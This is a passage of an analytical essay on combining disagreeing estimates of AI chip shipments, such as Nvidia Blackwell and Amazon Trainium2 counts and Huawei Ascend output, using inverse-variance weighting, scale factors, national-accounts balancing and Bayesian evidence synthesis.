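Company disclosures provide only a few tests of these ranges. Nvidia's Hopper count is a weak test because Epoch AI adjusted its prices after seeing it. Nvidia's count of 3 million Blackwells is just above even the widest range in the table. If Nvidia rounded up from 2.75 million, the count is inside the range that assumes shared errors but outside the one that assumes independent errors. The January data had no interval for Trainium2, but according to a note, Epoch AI was relatively confident that the total exceeded 2 million, while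 Amazon's count was 1.4 million.

The two misses are a reason to treat the published ranges as somewhat too narrow, particularly for chips without a revenue model. If both estimates had been well-calibrated 90% intervals with independent errors, the chance of missing both would be 1%. The actual evidence is weaker than that, because the Trainium2 statement was not a 90% interval and the Blackwell miss depends on rounding and on the period that Nvidia counted.

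A few successes would not have proved much either. Three out of three ranges would be correct 73% of the time if each had a 90% chance of being right, as a well-calibrated range should, but also 34% of the time if each had only a 70% chance. Twenty independent disclosures would make the two cases easier to distinguish, with about two misses expected in the first and six in the second. Dividing Nvidia's Blackwell total into quarters does not create extra tests, because the quarterly estimates share the same prices and Nvidia disclosed only the sum.

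Estimators could learn more if they saved each interval before a company disclosed a count and never revised the saved version. Epoch AI's changelog already records the main changes to its estimates, including the mistaken Trainium2 figure. Publishing the old intervals beside the new ones would let outsiders check the ranges as well as the central estimates.

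## Combining estimates that disagree

Averaging should be the last step in reconciling two estimates, and the earlier steps often make it unnecessary. The analyst first converts both estimates to the same definition and date, then checks each against hard limits such as packaging capacity, and then identifies the sources they share.

Estimates should count the same products before they are combined, as two figures for Nvidia's sales in China show. Eastmoney's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026) reports that the market-research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped there in the first half of 2026, a 34% market share according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). That is far more than the roughly 40,000 H200s that Nvidia could have sold there in the quarter to July, even with smuggled chips added. IDC is probably counting cheaper cards,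 as it seems to have done for 2025, so an average of the two figures would not be a valid estimate of either H200 sales or the wider range of chips IDC counts.

An estimate that breaks a hard limit should be corrected or dropped, because even a small weight would pull the combined estimate towards an impossible number. For example, the midpoint of Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate and Amazon's count would have been 39% too high, so Epoch AI was right to replace its figure. Most limits are less certain than a company's count, though. If a chip count exceeds TSMC's estimated packaging capacity by a few per cent, the analyst should recheck both numbers.

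### Agreement between estimates that share a source

Epoch AI's figures for wafers, packaging and memory are its estimate of how many chips the big designers made, converted into other units, so they don't count as three more estimates. Epoch AI takes the chip numbers from its sales model, where Nvidia's come mainly from revenue and prices, and multiplies them by the wafers or gigabytes of memory that each chip needs. If its price for the B300 is 10% too high, its count of B300s and its figures for the wafers and memory in them will all be 9% too low, but will still agree with one another.

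Epoch AI warns in its FAQ that any error in the chip counts "propagates downstream". It also cites "several independent analyst and industry estimates", including those of JP Morgan and TrendForce, as a reason for confidence. But JP Morgan has not published its method, and its analysts could easily have divided Nvidia's revenue by a price to estimate the number of chips, then converted that number into wafers. If so, JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000 wafers for 2024 and Epoch AI's estimate of 187,000 could both be wrong for the same reason.

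The value of an agreement depends on which inputs could have made it fail:

| Figures that agree | What they may share | What the agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's chip counts and its memory demand | The chip counts | Nothing, because one was calculated from the other |
| Epoch AI's and JP Morgan's wafers for Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia's revenue and the same price reports | Similar assumptions about packages per wafer; the chip count only if JP Morgan started from something else |
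| Unsold H20s from Nvidia's write-down and from Reuters | Possibly people at Nvidia | Epoch AI's estimate of what an H20 costs to make |
| Power per GPU from CoreWeave's disclosures and from server specifications | Nothing obvious | That CoreWeave's megawatts exclude cooling |

Comparing the wafer and memory demand implied by Epoch AI's chip counts with total supply is still useful because the supply figures come from other companies, but it can detect only counts that are too high.

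A rough formula shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of extra estimates. If n estimates are equally precise, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, they are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Four estimates with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Nobody can measure that correlation for shipment estimates, but an analyst can list the inputs to each estimate and see which ones are shared. For estimates with unpublished inputs, assuming a high correlation is safer than assuming none.

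### Weighting by precision

If two estimates count the same thing and neither breaks a limit, the more precise one should get more weight. The standard method is inverse-variance weighting, in which each estimate's weight is one divided by its variance, the square of its standard deviation. Shipment errors are mostly percentages, so the calculation works better on the logarithms of the estimates. For a 90% interval, the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

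σ = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ (2 × 1.645)

For Trainium2, for example, Epoch AI's later data-centre model gives 1.9 million chips, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's count is 1.4 million. Suppose this count could be wrong by a factor of 1.3 either way, because its date and the meaning of "landed" are uncertain.

| Source | Estimate | 90% interval | σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
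| Data centres | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.7 million | 0.222 | 34% |
| Amazon's count | 1.4 million | 1.08–1.82 million | 0.160 | 66% |

On a log scale, the weights become powers:

combined estimate = 1.9^0.34 × 1.4^0.66 ≈ 1.55 million

The combined standard deviation is 1 ÷ √(1/0.222² + 1/0.160²), or 0.130, which is smaller than either original. Multiplying it by 1.645 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of 1.24 above and below the combined estimate, so the interval runs from 1.26 to 1.92 million.

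That calculation treats the two errors as independent. They are probably not, because Epoch AI based its range for the New Carlisle site partly on Amazon's own statements about how many chips were there. If Amazon tends to announce chips before they are working, both estimates are too high. With a correlation of ρ, the weight on the data-centre estimate becomes:

weight = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

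Here σ₁ refers to the data-centre estimate and σ₂ to Amazon's count. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the weight from 34% to 20%. The combined estimate falls to 1.49 million, and its interval widens to 1.15–1.92 million.

When the correlation is above about 0.72, the formula gives the less precise estimate a negative weight. At 0.9, the combined estimate is 1.17 million, lower than both of the original estimates. This would be correct if the correlation and both standard deviations were known exactly. For shipment estimates they are guesses, so an analyst who believes that two errors are that closely linked should use only the more precise estimate.

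The result also depends heavily on the factor of 1.3 assumed for Amazon's count. Epoch AI suggests an error of around 10%. With a factor of 1.1, Amazon's count gets 94% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 1.43 million. Averaging therefore adds almost nothing to the company's own number for Trainium2. Averaging would be more useful for a chip with two decent outside estimates and no company disclosure.

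### Two estimates of OpenAI's fleet

The two estimates of OpenAI's computing power are better suited to combining because they start from different data. Epoch AI bases its main estimate on the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of each year. It divides that capacity by the power each chip needs in a server, assuming that OpenAI's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales between half a quarter and two quarters earlier. The second estimate uses OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year and divides that rate by the hourly rent of a GPU.

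| H100e at year-end | From power | From spending | Combined, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 412,000 (323,000–526,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 1.70 million (1.36–2.13 million) |

The agreement for 2025 is good evidence because an error in the watts per chip would not affect the spending estimate, and an error in rents would not affect the power estimate. But if both ranges are right and the errors are independent, the two medians would be this close, within 6% of each other, only about one time in six, so some of the closeness is luck.

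The estimates for 2024 are 32% apart. Their ranges overlap, so the gap could easily be chance, but rents give some reason to think the lower estimate, which is based on power, is too low. OpenAI's disclosed capacity tripled that year, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, the average fleet was about 61% of the year-end fleet, or 233,000 H100e if the power estimate is right. Spending $6.8 billion on that fleet comes to about $3.30 per H100e per hour. According to Epoch AI, one-year rents for an H100 fell from around $3 in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. The spending estimate implies about $2.50, which is easier to believe. The same check on the power estimates for 2025 gives about $2.10.

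OpenAI may have paid more than the going rate per H100e in 2024 because it still used older A100s, which probably gave less computing power for the money. Its cloud bill may also have included storage and other services. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly, whereas the spending estimate relies on a year-end rate inferred from annual totals. This is sensible, and using the combined figure instead would raise the 2024 estimate by only 7%.

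Growth is more sensitive to the choice of method. OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5-fold during 2025 according to the power estimates and 3.2-fold according to the spending estimates. An analyst who took 2024 from one method and 2025 from the other could get growth of 3.4-fold to 4.3-fold without any new evidence about growth.

### When the ranges do not overlap

Inverse-variance weighting takes the stated ranges at face value, so it always produces a narrower range, even when the estimates contradict each other. Physicists have the same problem with conflicting measurements. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the standard compilation of particle properties, widens the error of a weighted average by a scale factor:

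S = √(χ² ÷ (N − 1))

To get χ², the analyst divides each estimate's distance from the average by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. N is the number of estimates. If S is 1 or less, the estimates differ by no more than expected from their errors, and the analyst keeps the average as it is. If S is above 1, at least one of the errors is probably too small. The physicists do not know which, so they multiply every error by S. For the two Trainium2 estimates, S is 1.12, which widens the interval slightly, to between 1.22 and 1.97 million.

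The scale factor leaves the average unchanged. A random-effects model, which is common in medical research, instead adds the same extra variance to every estimate. This makes the weights more equal, so an estimate that looked very precise loses most of its extra weight. The added variance, which metrologists call "dark uncertainty", represents errors that nobody has identified. In simulations in *Bayesian model selection* (2021), random-effects intervals stayed reliable even when the data came from a scale-factor model, but scale-factor intervals failed badly on data from a random-effects model.

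Both methods need more estimates than shipment analysts usually have. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) applies them to 16 measurements of the strength of gravity, for which S is 3.6. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) gives a Bayesian version of the scale factor, which multiplies S by √((N − 1) ÷ (N − 3)). This makes the error 1.7 times as large when there are four estimates, and the formula can't be used with three or fewer.

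Two estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 show how plain inverse-variance weighting can go wrong. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 chips and SemiAnalysis's was 805,000, and neither came with a range. If each could be wrong by a factor of 1.3 either way, the weighting gives 401,000 chips, with an interval from 333,000 to 483,000 that excludes both original figures. The scale factor S is 6.2, and applying it widens the interval to about 130,000 to 1.26 million. A random-effects model gives the same answer here because the two errors are equal.

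The wide interval represents the uncertainty better, but its centre still falls between two incompatible estimates. The centre also depends on the method. If SemiAnalysis's error were only 10%, the centre would be 684,000 chips with the scale-factor method and 404,000 with the random-effects model.

When S is very large, the Particle Data Group may choose not to average the measurements. It also rarely averages upper limits with measurements. The Commerce Department's figure was an upper limit on how many chips Huawei could make, and it may not have covered chips with dies from TSMC. Averaging it with SemiAnalysis's count would therefore combine an upper limit with an estimate, and the two may cover different sets of chips.

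IDC's half-year figures also make a 2025 total of 400,000 hard to defend. According to Eastmoney, IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. For the 2025 total to be 400,000, Huawei would have had to ship fewer than 100,000 chips in the second half of that year and then almost six times as many in the next half. IDC's counts may include weaker Ascends, but that is unlikely to explain such a swing.

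It would be better to publish two scenarios for Huawei's Ascend 910. The first is how many chips Huawei shipped, whatever the origin of their dies, which is probably 700,000 to 800,000. The second is how many it could have made from Chinese dies alone. The Commerce Department estimated at most 200,000 and SemiAnalysis estimated several times more, and nobody has published enough evidence to resolve the disagreement. A reader who needs one number can choose the scenario that fits their question.

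Support from more analysts does not by itself make the higher figures for all Ascends right. The Particle Data Group cites the physicist B. N. Taylor's finding that the main group of measurements is quite often wrong and the outlier right. Taylor concluded that which data to include matters more than how to average them. For Huawei, which estimates to include depends on whether SemiAnalysis, Bernstein and IDC had separate sources.

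### Making the parts add up

Sometimes the analyst has estimates of several parts and a separate figure for their total. National statisticians face this problem all the time, because a country's total income should equal its total spending but the measured figures never quite match. Stone, Champernowne and Meade (1942), in *The Precision of National Income Estimates*, introduced a way to remove such discrepancies. It changes every figure a little, and changes the least reliable figures most. The general formula, as given by Egginton (1990), in *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts*, is:

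x* = x − VAᵀ(AVAᵀ)⁻¹Ax

Here x is the list of original figures, x* is the adjusted list, A describes which figures must add up to which, and V contains the variances of their errors. If there is only one total and the errors are independent, the formula becomes much simpler:

adjustment to a figure = discrepancy × its variance ÷ sum of all the variances

The large cloud companies' share of Nvidia's revenue is a suitable test. Analysts estimated that in 2024 Microsoft accounted for 21%, Amazon and Google for 8% each and Oracle for 5%, a total of 42%. Nvidia reported a share of about 50% for the quarter to July 2025, eight percentage points higher. The errors in the table are assumptions, and Oracle's is the largest because only one firm had estimated its purchases.

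| | Starting share | Assumed error, in points | Adjusted share | Epoch AI's share for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 1 | 21.4% | 21% |
| Amazon | 8% | 2 | 9.7% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | 2 | 9.7% | about 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 3 | 8.8% | 7–8% |
| Total of the four | 42% | – | 49.6% | 46–47% |
| Nvidia's statement | 50% | 1 | 49.6% | – |

Epoch AI reached its shares by judgement, in what it calls "an exercise in reconciliation". It looked for shares that fitted all of Nvidia's quarterly statements and kept Microsoft, Meta and Oracle close to a 3:2:1 ratio, based on their capital spending. It then raised Oracle's share above that ratio because Oracle spends so much of its budget on equipment. Epoch AI's total is lower than the formula's mainly because it covers a full year, including a final quarter in which the hyperscalers' share fell.

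The results are similar because the assumed errors resemble Epoch AI's judgements. Epoch AI left Microsoft's share unchanged because the company's capital spending suggested that the share had been stable, and assuming an error of one point has nearly the same effect. With an error of two points, the formula would have raised the share to 22.5%.

Epoch AI's approach can use evidence that is hard to put into a formula, such as reports that Amazon and Google had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. But readers cannot tell how much confidence Epoch AI had in each input, or what the shares would have been if it had trusted Nvidia's statement less. With the formula, they can change the error assigned to one input and recalculate.

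However, the formula is no more objective than the error estimates put into it. Egginton points out that when an analyst chooses the reliabilities, the adjustments simply reflect the analyst's prior beliefs. Britain's Central Statistical Office tried asking the people who compiled each figure for a 90% range, but some compilers were more pessimistic than others. The choice of reliabilities matters more as the system grows. *A Balanced System of National Accounts for the United Kingdom* (1984) used subjective reliabilities to balance 262 accounts at once.

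A bigger weakness is that the method assumes errors are as likely to be positive as negative. Egginton used 500 sets of artificial accounts to test three ways of setting the reliabilities. When the errors included a consistent bias, all three usually produced averages that differed from the true values, even though the accounts balanced perfectly. The cloud shares could have the same problem. If Nvidia's "large cloud" group included CoreWeave, the shares of the other four companies should not add up to 50%, and the formula would spread CoreWeave's purchases among them.

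Errors can also persist from one period to the next, as price errors do in shipment models. *Balanced Estimates of National Accounts When Measurement Errors are Autocorrelated* (Solomou and Weale, 1993) explains that the balancing should allow for this. Adjusting each quarter separately could distort a model's growth rates, which may have been its most accurate part.

Epoch AI's "other" category of chip owners is an extreme case of constrained adjustment, because it absorbs the whole discrepancy. An analyst with even a rough independent estimate of the smaller clouds' chips could spread the discrepancy more sensibly.

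### One model for all the evidence

In Bayesian evidence synthesis, the analyst builds a single model of the unknown quantities, such as prices, revenue shares and chip counts, and gives each a starting range. Each piece of evidence then shifts the estimates of all the quantities it bears on. Constrained adjustment can be seen as a simple version of this method, with the original figures and their errors as the starting ranges.

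Nvidia's Blackwell sales illustrate how this differs from ordinary averaging. Epoch AI's model estimates that Nvidia had sold 2.54 million packages by October 2025 at an average price of about $39,000, for $99 billion of revenue. Nvidia's count was 3 million. If the price could be wrong by 13% either way, and the revenue and Nvidia's count by 10% each, combining the evidence gives about 2.9 million packages, with an interval from 2.6 to 3.1 million. Because revenue equals packages times price, the higher count also lowers the estimated average price by 7%, to about $36,000, and raises estimated Blackwell revenue by almost 5%. The price changes more because it was less certain than the revenue.

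The lower price could then improve the estimates for later quarters, for which Nvidia has published no count. Epoch AI applied the same idea informally to the Hopper generation, but adjusted only the price, not revenue.

An analyst can also build supply limits into the model. Demand for memory exceeded supply in about 5% of Epoch AI's runs, and discarding those runs would favour combinations with fewer chips, less memory per chip or a larger memory market.

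A single model can also hide mistakes. If two price reports both trace back to SemiAnalysis and the analyst enters them separately, the model counts the same evidence twice and produces an uncertainty range that is too narrow.

### What a published estimate should state

To combine estimates properly, readers need to know what each one counts, at what stage, where and up to which date. They also need its range and confidence level, its main sources, the assumptions the estimator treated as certain when calculating the range, and any disclosure the estimator used to adjust the model.

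Epoch AI publishes far more detail about its estimates than most analysts do, including its code. But it shows its intervals in the table view and in notes that appear when a reader points at the chart, so someone who copies a number from the chart can easily miss the range. Its documents also don't always match. The FAQ for its component estimates gives a 12-week lag for logic wafers, while the methodology uses 10 weeks.

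The Particle Data Group has two practices worth copying. It lists the measurements it left out, often with the reason, and publishes the scale factor with each widened error so that readers can undo the adjustment.

Epoch AI's Blackwell figure is a good candidate for rewriting. The short version is that Nvidia had sold 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. A fuller version could read:

By 26 October 2025, Nvidia had sold an estimated 2.5 million Blackwell packages outside China (90% interval: 2.2 to 3.0 million). Each package contains two dies. The estimate counts chips when Nvidia books the sale, so it includes some that were not yet running. It is Nvidia's reported compute revenue divided by prices of $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300. The interval assumes that price errors persist from quarter to quarter and does not allow for sales of cheaper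 Blackwell models. Nvidia's own count, which was not used to set these prices, is 3 million packages, rounded. Combining the two gives 2.9 million (2.6 to 3.1 million).

The fuller version gives the revenue-based estimate of 2.5 million separately from the combined estimate of 2.9 million. The combined estimate is the best available count, but readers need the revenue-based one to judge how well the revenue method works, because the combined estimate already includes Nvidia's figure.
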